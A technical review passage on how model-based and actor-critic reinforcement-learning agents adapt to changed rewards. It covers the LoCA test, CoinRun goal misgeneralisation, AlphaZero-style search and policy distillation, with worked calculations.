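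Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* and applied it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a world model from images. Both failed, and much of the failure came from wrong reward predictions rather than correction lag.

### The LoCA test

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, while T2 stays at 2. Inside the zone the agent should still go to T1, but from almost everywhere else it should now go to T2. In the grid version of the test, γ is 0.97, so doubling a reward makes up for almost 23 extra steps.

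| Phase | Reward at T1 | Where training episodes start | What the phase isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Anywhere | Whether the agent can learn the original task |
| 2 | 1 | Only in the zone around T1 | Whether a local change alters its choices in places it does not revisit |
| 3 | 1 | Anywhere | Whether it can relearn from direct experience |

At regular intervals, the experimenters pause learning and start the agent outside the zone as well, to see where it goes. Wan and colleagues call an agent adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it fails Phase 1, they draw no conclusion about its adaptivity.

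Phase 2 is the main test. The agent sees the new reward at T1 but gets no new experience of the routes to either goal, so it has to combine the new reward with what it already knows about the rest of the environment. Phase 3 is a check on the result. If an agent still does badly in Phase 3, it may be unable to learn the changed task at all, or its learning rate may have shrunk too far.

### Why two of three simple planners failed

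Wan and colleagues first tested three planners on a small grid. None had a stored policy. Each looked ahead with its model and took the action with the highest predicted value, apart from occasional random moves. At every time step, each planner also used its model to recompute the value of one state. They differed in which state they chose and how far ahead the model predicted:

| Planner | Model predicts | Value recomputed for | Adapted in Phase 2 |
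|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | 1 step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| mb-1-c | 1 step ahead | The current state | No |
| mb-2-r | 2 steps ahead | A random state | No |

All three learned the original task about equally fast, so their learning speed did not predict how they would handle the change. In Phase 2 the two failing planners mostly moved back and forth and got no reward. They did worse than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, which kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

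The planner mb-1-c failed because it recomputed values only for the state it was in. During Phase 2 it never left the zone around T1, so its values everywhere else stayed out of date. Wan and colleagues call this the first of four failure modes.

The second failure mode, which affected mb-2-r, is a model that depends on the old policy, even though the agent has no separate actor. The model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, which also depends on the agent's next action. In Phase 1 that next action was usually a move towards T1, so the model predicts that the agent will usually turn back after a step towards T2, which makes the step look useless.

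Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect with models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. Their measure, regret, adds up the training steps in the final phase, weighted by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2 in time:

| Steps predicted at once | Regret when learning the changed task from scratch | Regret after Phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
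| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead helped an agent that started from scratch but made an experienced agent much slower to adapt. With the five-step model, the earlier training gave no advantage.

They also tested MuZero, an agent that plans by searching ahead with a learned model, on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and zero for an ideal planner. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to a variant of the first failure mode. MuZero trains its value estimates on targets it stored when it visited each state, so during Phase 2 the targets for states outside the zone do not change.

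### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm

For the larger agents, Wan and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated arm made of two connected bars. The agent sees 64-by-64-pixel images and controls how fast the bars turn. It earns a reward for each time step the tip of the arm is on a target, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The modified version has two targets in opposite corners, with a one-way zone around one of them.

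PlaNet has no policy network. At each step it generates many action sequences, predicts the reward of each with its world model, and generates new sequences similar to the best ones. In this experiment it compared 4,000 sequences of 50 actions at a time and repeated the process 25 times. DreamerV2 instead trains an actor and a critic on imagined episodes from its world model. The actor then picks actions without search.

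Both agents train their world model on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Wan and colleagues tried two versions of each agent, one that kept all its old data and one that cleared the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither version of either agent adapted in Phase 2, even with the best settings the researchers found.

The two versions failed for different reasons. In the version that kept the old data, the world model continued to overestimate the reward at T1 because many of its training examples still showed a reward of 4. This is the third failure mode. In the version that cleared the old data, DreamerV2's world model predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong because all the new data came from the zone around T1 and the network lost what it had learned elsewhere.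 This is the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting, which is common when neural networks train only on new data.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later quantified this dilemma. After the drop, DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. With a small buffer, it predicted about 1 but had forgotten the reward at T2.

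A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of its examples. If a fraction f of the examples from T1 are stale, the prediction is 4f + 1(1 − f), or 1 + 3f. When half are stale, this equals 2.5, which is still above the 2 available at T2. The prediction falls below 2 only when fewer than a third are stale, so the agent would need more than two new examples from T1 for every old one before its model ranked the goals correctly.

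Wan and colleagues found one method that avoided all four failure modes, a modified version of an older algorithm called linear Dyna. It plans from states the agent has actually visited and uses features that limit how much learning in one place affects predictions elsewhere. On the hill-climbing task it almost reached the best possible return in Phase 2. A neural-network version did not adapt well, again because its model was inaccurate.

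### Telling a wrong model from a lagging actor

PlaNet's failure shows that a wrong model alone can keep an agent going to an obsolete goal. PlaNet plans from scratch at every step, so it has no stored policy that could be out of date. If its model predicts a reward of 2.5 at T1 and 2 at T2, even a perfect search will still choose T1 from most positions.

DreamerV2's actor learned from predictions with the same error. Nothing in these predictions would have led a critic to rank T2 above T1, so the correction lag would not have begun. Re-estimating the values more often would not have helped, since each new estimate would have come from the same wrong rewards.

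These results do not show that DreamerV2's actor would have responded quickly to a correct model. In one run that kept the old data, Wan and colleagues extended Phase 3 well beyond its usual length, but the agent still did not leave the worse target. New examples from T1 should gradually have lowered the model's estimate during that time. They report only the agent's return for this run, so we cannot rule out that the actor contributed to the delay.

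To measure the actor's share, an experimenter could freeze DreamerV2's world model after Phase 2 and use it for a search like PlaNet's, without the actor. Comparing the search with the actor would give one of these results:

| Search with the frozen model goes to | Actor goes to | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | T2 | None |
| T2 | T1 | The actor, or the critic that trains it |
| T1 | T1 | The model, possibly with a lagging actor as well |

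The search has to look far enough ahead to reach either target, which takes about 25 actions on average in Reacher. A shorter search would have to rely on the critic to estimate all value beyond its last step, so a stale critic could make a correct model look wrong.

If both agents go to T1, a second test can reveal a lagging actor. The experimenter replaces the predicted rewards with the true ones, keeps the rest of the model fixed, and continues training the actor and critic on imagined episodes. The experimenter can then count how many actor updates the correction takes. These updates need no more visits to the real environment, but the imagined episodes have to start outside the zone around T1.

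Nijjer (2026) ran a related test in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, using agents from the DreamerV3 family, which succeeded DreamerV2. The agents learned several tasks in sequence and kept all their old data. Their world models still distinguished the rewarding situations in the old tasks, and their value estimates were intact, but the actors no longer performed those tasks.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore a lost skill using only imagined episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. Training the actor to copy its own actions from episodes that the world model had scored succeeded in all three, although both methods used the same episodes. This is direct evidence that an actor can fail while the model and the values remain sound. It also fits the earlier calculations, in which copying the best action changed a settled policy much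 faster than a policy gradient did.

Nijjer's experiment has only three runs per condition. Its agents had lost a skill that was still useful, whereas an agent in LoCA has to give up a goal that is no longer the best. The method that restored the lost skill may not remove an obsolete one as quickly.

### Repairing the model

As a remedy, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose forgetting old data only where new data has arrived. They first train a network to recognise which states are close together, meaning that the agent can get from one to the other in few actions. When a new example arrives, their local-forgetting buffer, LoFo, deletes the oldest stored example from nearby states if it already holds enough of them. This soon removes the stale rewards around T1 but keeps the data about T2.

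PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, the method removes the outdated reward but keeps the surrounding images and actions. The model can then learn how the arm moves without learning the old reward.

With a LoFo buffer, DreamerV2 and PlaNet both came close to the best possible return in Phase 2, whereas both failed with ordinary buffers. DreamerV2 with LoFo also correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. On the hill-climbing task, a simpler agent adapted with a LoFo buffer of about 30,000 examples but failed with an ordinary buffer of 4.5 million.

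LoFo changes DreamerV2's data but not the rule that updates its actor, and the actor still learned to go to T2. The actor could therefore follow a corrected model within Phase 2, which lasted 1.5 million steps. This limits how much of the original failure could be due to the actor, but it does not measure the actor's lag behind the model, because the model was improving at the same time.

A large ordinary buffer can work for a while. On a grid with only 256 distinct states, agents with the two largest buffers initially came close to the best return in Phase 2 and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of old data. But the largest buffer had room for all 1.8 million steps of the experiment, so it should have lost almost no data. Dilution is a more likely cause for that buffer, since by the end only about a sixth of the data came from Phase 1.

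*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) addresses dilution directly. Its agent groups states by reward and predicts each group's rewards with a separate part of the network, called a head. In LoCA the groups are T1, T2 and everywhere else. During Phase 1 the agent trains on equal amounts of data from each group, regardless of how much it has collected in each.

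When the agent receives an unfamiliar reward, it identifies the group, deletes that group's old data and retrains only the corresponding head. The rest of the world model stays frozen, so retraining cannot erase the learned prediction of the reward at T2. The agent still updates its values using predictions from all three heads.

PlaNet and Dreamer both adapted with partial models, much faster than with LoFo. Memory use and running time were about the same as for the unmodified agents. The results were similar in two harder versions of the test, one with random variation in the rewards and another that also made the zone around T1 slippery after the change. Alver and colleagues cite the Dreamer papers of 2020, 2021 and 2023 but don't say which version they ran. They took Dreamer's settings from the 2023 experiments with DreamerV2, so the result is weak evidence about DreamerV3.

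Both repairs depend on thorough exploration at the start and on a reliable way to group similar states. LoCA makes grouping easy for partial models because it has only three levels of reward. LoFo relies on a map of which states are close together. The agent learns this map early and never updates it, so it might delete the wrong data if the environment's layout changed.

### Newer world-model agents

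More recent work confirms that stale data can also mislead newer agents, although most of these studies change the environment's dynamics rather than its reward. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) instead changed the reward, by varying the target speed of a simulated hopping robot between episodes. An ordinary Dreamer agent struggled with the change, while agents that also took the current task into account adapted.

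*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot after doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors. Agents that continued training with all their old data never recovered. Agents that discarded the stale data recovered quickly. Agents that started a new model of the robot's movement also recovered quickly, but only after a second sharp drop in performance. The comparison used three runs, and the researchers gave the agents the exact time of the change.

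Discarding old data hurts performance if the change is temporary or never comes. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DreamerV3 did better after a permanent change if it trained only on recent data, but worse if the old conditions kept returning. When nothing changed, training only on the last 10,000 steps reduced its score from 936 to 735. Regularly clearing the buffer as a precaution would therefore make the agent worse during stable periods.

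Some methods avoid this by updating only the part of the model affected by the change. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) retrains DreamerV3's predictions of movement and freezes its predictions of reward. This makes sense for a damaged robot whose goal hasn't changed. But if the goal had lost its value, freezing the reward predictions would preserve the error that LoCA tests for.

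The time needed to adapt also depends on the size of the change. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3 agent driving a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in the car's dynamics and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real car. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work.

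*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still cites the PlaNet and DreamerV2 results as evidence that learning a model and searching with it do not guarantee selective revision, the ability to correct what has changed and keep the rest. It also notes that LoCA is a narrow test, with a single local change in reward and episodes that always start afresh. The 2026 experiments on changed dynamics do not settle whether an unmodified DreamerV3 would pass LoCA.

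## CoinRun: an actor and a critic that favour different things

An actor and a critic trained on the same reward can favour different things in a situation that was not part of their training. Researchers found a clear case in CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents perform on new levels.

### The game and the moved coin

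The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. An episode ends when the character collects the coin, dies by touching an enemy or another obstacle, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as its designer wants.

The coin is always at the far right, so going to the coin and going right earn the same reward. To separate the two, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

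The version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* published in 2022 reports the same behaviour in ten training runs with different random seeds. Goal misgeneralisation is now the usual name for this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

An agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 per cent. Over so many levels, the 3.63-point gap cannot be due to chance, but it does not show that the agent was aiming for the coin. A trained agent dies and gets stuck less often than the baseline,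 so it runs past more coins and hits more of them. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

Testing one agent twice, with the coin visible and then invisible, is more informative. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) using an agent trained with V-MPO, another actor-critic method. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes was almost the same in both tests. Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the visible coin less often than an agent that ignored coins completely would have. The coin may therefore have influenced their policy somewhat, although a tendency to run right explains most of its behaviour.

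Koch and colleagues also tested a game called Keys and Chests, which is closer to the key room. The agent collects keys in a maze. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The surplus keys were an obsolete means, and collecting them delayed the reward. However, Koch and colleagues analysed the actor and critic separately only in CoinRun.

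### A critic that values the wall and an actor that walks through it

To find out what the critic had learned, Koch and colleagues averaged its output over 950 images from CoinRun levels. The images showed the beginning, middle and end of a level, and the area past the end, each with and without a coin in view.

The critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference in any of the four places. If the critic had learned to predict reward from the coin, its estimate should have risen when a coin was close and stayed low at the end of a level without one.

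Koch and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence than the averages because it is hard to tell from them whether a feature raises or lowers the value (deadly buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it). They also don't show whether the coin still mattered somewhat.

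So far the actor and critic seem to agree, since the critic gives the end of the level a high value and the actor runs there. To separate them, Koch and colleagues replaced the solid end wall with one the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An agent that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

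The critic had thus learned to associate reward with a place, while the actor had learned to move in a direction. Koch and colleagues call the actor's learned objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", where a proxy is something other than the reward that coincided with it in training.

Walking into the wall may be consistent with the critic's high value there. A high value beside the wall means only that the coin should follow shortly. In training it did, usually after another step to the right, so an actor would have learned to take that step in the state the critic valued most.

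The agent's behaviour beyond the wall is better evidence of a disagreement. By then no reward has arrived and the critic's estimate has fallen. Suppose the value is 9 at the wall and 4 beyond it, with the experiment's discount rate of 0.999. Passing through the wall then gives a temporal-difference error of 0.999 × 4 − 9, or about −5, and stepping back gives about +5. If training had resumed there with the same critic, the first policy updates would have pushed the agent back towards the wall. The critic's values indicate how the next updates would change the policy, and that can differ greatly from what the policy does now.

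### How one reward produced two proxies

The actor and the critic learn from the same episodes but have different targets. The critic is trained to predict the discounted return. The coin is worth 10, so for an agent certain to reach it, the value is 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.5 if the coin is 50 steps away and 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰ = 8.2 if it is 200 steps away. (Training rescales rewards, which changes these numbers but not their ratio.) An accurate critic therefore has to account for how far away the coin is and how likely the agent is to die first.

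The actor only has to choose an action that works, which in most places is to run or jump right, whether the coin is 50 steps away or 200. The end wall helps predict the return, but it is of little use to an actor that always goes right.

The actor's and critic's errors also differ. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, found that the noise levels in value learning and policy learning differ by an order of magnitude. Training the two independently, apart from a constrained distillation phase, significantly improved performance. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) found that a critic trained on many environments is harder to optimise, and more likely to memorise its training data, than a critic trained on one. A critic that has memorised its training levels can misjudge a new level even if the actor handles it well. These findings explain why the actor and critic can make different mistakes, but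 not why this critic came to favour the wall.

The policy updates keep the actor roughly in line with the critic in the states the agent visits during training. They give no weight to states it never visits, and nothing else in PPO's objective compares the actor's choice with the critic's ranking. Since the end wall was solid throughout training, no agent had been on the far side, so no update had penalised a disagreement between actor and critic there.

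### Shared layers

The actor and the critic in this experiment process the image through the same convolutional layers, and each then has its own layers on top. Whatever features let the critic recognise the end wall are therefore also available to the actor, and the two disagree because they use those features differently.

Sharing layers also complicates refreshing the critic. Suppose a shared feature f contributes wf to the value and uf to the score for going right, where w and u are learned weights. A refresh that changes f by Δf to correct the value also changes the score by uΔf. Δf depends on the value error and w, not on u, so the score may rise or fall. The agent's behaviour could change before any policy update, and might well get worse.

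*Phasic Policy Gradient* reports that interference between policy and value training can harm performance when the two share parameters. To address this, it alternates between training the policy and distilling useful features from the value function into the shared network. In CoinRun, a designer could avoid the interference by retraining only the critic's own layers, but this would leave the policy unchanged.

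### Varying the coin's position

Training on more varied levels prevents most of the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Even 2 per cent greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level but over a smaller range, the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. The agent learned to collect the coin wherever it was, including positions much further left than any in training.

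A little variety in training is not always enough. Koch and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese at random in a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until it was quite large.

All these experiments varied the levels during the original training, so the variety prevented a habit from forming rather than removing an existing one. Because the actor and the critic trained on the same varied levels, the improvement cannot be traced to either one.

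Armstrong and colleagues came closer to correcting an existing habit. They work partly at Aligned AI and tested the company's proprietary method, ACE. It compared images from the original levels with unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the second, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on that estimated reward.

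It then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. So a corrected reward can change behaviour when policy training continues, and here the extra training took only a two-thousandth of the original number of steps. But Armstrong and colleagues did not track when the critic began to favour the coin, so the correction lag can't be calculated from their result.

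### Reading an agent's aims from its critic

Someone who inspected only the critic in CoinRun would expect the agent to stop at the end wall. Lowering the critic's estimate for the wall would not show that the agent had stopped running right. Checking that requires watching what the agent does, preferably with learning frozen so that the test does not change the policy. The experiment covers one game and one type of network, so it shows that an actor and a critic can favour different things in this way, but not how often they do.

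The CoinRun experiment also does not show an actor keeping an obsolete habit despite a correct critic. Both the actor and the critic were wrong about the coin, and Koch and colleagues did not correct the critic and then measure the actor. They suggest, but did not test, that a similar mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true values. Nijjer's DreamerV3 agents are better evidence for such a mismatch, although their actors had lost a useful skill rather than kept an obsolete habit.

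Refreshing the CoinRun critic might not even make it favour the coin in the states where that matters most. As with the levers behind the door, its estimates would depend on the current policy, which runs right and hits the moved coin about 59 per cent of the time. Ignoring discounting, an accurate critic would value the start of a level at about 5.9 on average. Once the agent was past the coin, the value would be close to zero, because this policy almost never turns back. If the coin were ten steps behind the agent, one step left would also be worth almost nothing, because the policy would then go right again.

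An experimenter could measure both delays by retraining only the critic's own layers on levels with moved coins, then resuming policy updates while the critic keeps learning. In states just past the coin, the first delay would end when the critic assigned a higher value to turning back than to going right. The second, the correction lag, would run from then until the agent turned back more often than it kept going right.

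## Policies distilled from a search, a teacher or a dataset

The CoinRun actor learned from advantages, so a corrected critic would have changed its next updates directly. A distilled policy copies choices from a search, another policy or a record of past behaviour, so a corrected critic can affect it only by first changing those choices.

### How AlphaZero copies its own search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network gives each possible move a probability P and estimates the value v of the position. A search uses these outputs to explore lines of play and counts how often it tries each move. The program chooses its moves according to these counts, and training then moves the network's probabilities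 towards them. The next search uses the updated network.

The network minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln P(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The second term trains the policy, and it contains no value. A better estimate of v affects the policy only by changing where the search goes.

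The search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, n(a) is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the averages for the moves along the path.

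Suppose there are two moves. The old one has Q = 0.2 and P = 0.99. The new one has P = 0.01, and the network would correctly value the position after it at 0.6. But the search hasn't visited that position, so it scores the new move's Q as 0. With c = 1.25, after N visits to the old move the two scores are

old: 0.2 + 1.2375√N / (1 + N)

new: 0.0125√N

The new move's score overtakes the old one's only after about 430 simulations, and until then the search does not use the correct estimate of 0.6.

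After the first visit, the new move has a Q of 0.6 and receives nearly every further simulation. The correction therefore reaches the policy only if the search is large enough.

Published budgets fall on both sides of 430. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per search. Its successor MuZero used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari video games, according to Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of such programs, used 200 in board games and as few as 2 in Atari. The game-playing program Olivaw, described in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), used 100, 200 or 400. In the example, these budgets would have the following effects:

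| Simulations per search | Visits to the new move | Lowest P at which the new move gets a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4.1% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 400 | 0 | 1.05% |
| 800 | about 370 | 0.7% |

With 800 simulations, the new move gets 46 per cent of the visits, so training raises the move's probability in the network from 1 per cent towards 46. The next search then reaches the move sooner and gives it a larger share of the visits. If each move has its own score and η = 0.1, copying the visit shares makes the policy prefer the new move after about 33 updates. The softmax policy gradient would need about 1,350 for the same value gap.

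With 400 simulations, every visit goes to the old move. The network then learns to lower the new move's probability, P, although its own value estimate is higher for that move. After about 230 such updates, P falls below 0.7 per cent, and even a search of 800 simulations would miss the new move. After 1,000 updates, P is about 0.3 per cent, and the search would need more than 2,000 simulations to visit the new move once.

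The required search grows quickly as the new move becomes rarer. The first visit comes after about 15 simulations at P = 0.1 and after about 27,600 at P = 0.001. The full rule also lets c grow with N. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) notes that this growth is negligible while N is far below 19,652. The growth therefore hardly affects the example, but including it would roughly halve the 27,600 figure.

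MuZero can make the wait longer because it rescales every Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the search so far. If the old move's value is the highest, its Q becomes 1, and the wait for the new move grows to several thousand simulations.

### Root noise

AlphaZero reduces this problem during training by adding random noise to the probabilities at the root, the position from which the search starts:

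P′(a) = (1 − ε)P(a) + εx(a)

The numbers x(a) are random shares that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* used ε = 0.25, as in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. With only two moves, an average draw raises the new move's probability from 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, and the search first visits it after about ten simulations.

Noise helps less when there are more legal moves. In a position with 30, Olivaw's rule usually gives most of the noise to a few of them. If the other moves take up few visits, the new move would get a visit in about 6 per cent of searches with 50 simulations, and a little under 2 per cent of the visits over all searches. That is more than its probability of 1 per cent, so copying would now strengthen it, but slowly. The noise also applies only at the root, so it doesn't help the search find a neglected reply several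 moves ahead.

Some noise sped up MuZero's correction, but too much prevented it. After the reward drop in the hill-climbing test by van Seijen and colleagues, MuZero's regret was lowest with ε = 0.2, at 2,240, compared with 5,930 with ε = 0.1 and 4,350 with ε = 0.4. With ε at 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer converged to the correct policy.

Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations did not substantially change the results. This is compatible with the selection rule, because doubling the budget only lowers the required probability from 4.1 to 2.6 per cent in the two-move example. However, MuZero's stale value targets may also have contributed to the delay.

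### Searches that guarantee an improvement

A small search can produce a worse policy than the one it started from. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions, whose values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable actions and picks the better one earns 0.

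They point out that root noise doesn't guarantee an improvement either, and propose a different search. This search adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the policy's scores and selects several actions with the highest totals. It then divides its simulations among them and repeatedly drops the weaker half. If the values are correct, the final choice is on average at least as good as the policy's own choice.

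The training target changes as well. Instead of copying visit counts, the network copies a policy whose scores are

new score = old score + (50 + most visits to any action) × Q(a)

If the search never visits an action, the method uses the current policy's estimated value in place of that action's Q-value. The action therefore keeps roughly its old probability, whereas a target based on visit counts would be zero.

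In the two-move example, 50 simulations would give each move 25 visits. Multiplying the value gap of 0.4 by 75 adds 30 to the new move's relative score. This is more than the old move's lead of 4.6, so the network would learn to choose the new move almost every time.

Danihelka and colleagues found that the method matched earlier results on Go, chess and Atari and did significantly better when the search was small. They write that AlphaZero already works well with many simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) also uses the method because it does better with small searches. None of these experiments changed the game during training, so the method's advantage in dropping an obsolete means is calculated rather than measured.

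### Fresh searches with an old network

Once training has stopped, the search can still change the program's actions, but it has to overcome the frozen network's influence again at every step. Tamassia and Böhmer tested this in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), using 8-by-8 mazes with two walls that each had a hole at one end. They trained AlphaZero agents on one arrangement of holes, moved the holes, and gave the search a correct model of the new maze.

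When both holes moved to the opposite ends, the standard search did badly even with a relatively large budget. Removing the policy's probabilities from the selection rule improved the results in some of the other mazes, but they were still far worse than those of the researchers' method.

This experiment shows why ignoring an old policy may not be enough when the value network is just as outdated. An agent that walks into a blocked hole stays where it is, and the network still assigns that square a high value. Only the discount factor of 0.95 per step reduces it, so the agent would have to bump into the wall 14 times along one simulated path before the value there fell by half. The experiment doesn't show what a refreshed critic would have done.

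Tamassia and Böhmer's solution removes the exploration term by setting c to 0, keeps the useful part of the search tree after each move, and blocks any path that revisits a square. With all three changes, the agents performed almost perfectly even with small searches. Without the block on revisiting squares, their performance in the reversed mazes fell close to zero.

These fresh searches changed what the agent did but not what its network had learned. For the change to last, the network has to be trained to copy the new searches' results. A version of MuZero called Reanalyze searches stored positions again with the latest network and uses the new results as policy targets in 80 per cent of updates. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it to learn from less data, but it would also replace outdated targets. Each new search still begins with the network's own probabilities, though, so a small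 search could miss the same move again.

### A student without a critic

Distillation from a teacher needs no search. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained networks to copy agents that had learned Atari games through Q-learning. Parisotto and colleagues (2016) built the multi-task agent that Laroche and Tachet des Combes cite.

With exact updates and a separate score for each action, the student's rule is

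h(a) ← h(a) + η d(s) [π_teacher(a|s) − π_student(a|s)]

where d(s) is the weight of state s in the data. As with the copied expert in the key room, correcting the teacher's critic does nothing for the student until the teacher's choices change and the student trains on them.

When distillation resumes, the student can catch up quickly. Suppose it fetches the key 99 times in 100 and the teacher now always goes straight to the box. With η = 0.1 and full weight on the start position, the student needs about 28 updates to prefer the box.

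The new data must cover the states where the right choice has changed. It must also outweigh the old data if the student's observations don't show the change. If a locked box and an unlocked box look the same, and a fraction f of the examples comes from the old teacher, the student learns to fetch the key with probability f. It is more likely to go straight to the box only when more than half of the examples are new. If the boxes look different, the student can learn both responses, and the old examples need not interfere.

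A dataset from the teacher's own episodes may omit states that only the student reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher supplies targets for the states the student reaches. In the earlier example with a door and two levers, a corrected teacher would recommend the door at the start, even though the student still pulls the wrong lever behind it. The student would soon reach the levers and receive targets there too. With η = 1, it would prefer both the door and the green lever after five exact updates. The ordinary policy gradient took about 31,800 updates just to prefer the door.

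Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, applies this approach to language models. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. The training minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's own choices. With exact updates, this gives

h(a) ← h(a) + η π_student(a) [r(a) − r̄]

where r(a) = ln π_teacher(a) − ln π_student(a), and r̄ is its average under the student's policy. The probability factor is back, so the student again learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. But the teacher's score compensates for much of this, because r(a) is large when the teacher favours an action that the student neglects. If the student chooses the old means 99 per cent of the time and the teacher chooses the new one 99 per cent of the time, the student needs about 68 updates at η = 0.1. A softmax policy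 gradient with a value gap of 1 needs 541.

The same method can bring back old behaviour. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on company documents, which made it worse at following instructions. Distilling from an earlier version of the model restored most of that ability. Using an old version as the teacher could also restore an obsolete means that later training had removed.

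### Copying into a fresh network

Starting with a new network does not remove an obsolete means if the teacher still has it. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) studied a related effect in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's data changes as its policy improves, and the network can retain features from the early data that make it perform worse in new situations. Their method periodically distils the current agent into a newly initialised network, which then continues training. This improved performance on levels the agents had not seen in training.

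The fresh network loses some traces of earlier training, but it is trained to reproduce the current policy. If the teacher fetches the key 99 times in 100, a student that copies it accurately does the same. When each action has its own score, the softmax policy gradient needs as many updates to correct the student as to correct the teacher, because the lag depends on the current probabilities. A fresh neural network might generalise a later correction better, but Igl and colleagues did not test that.

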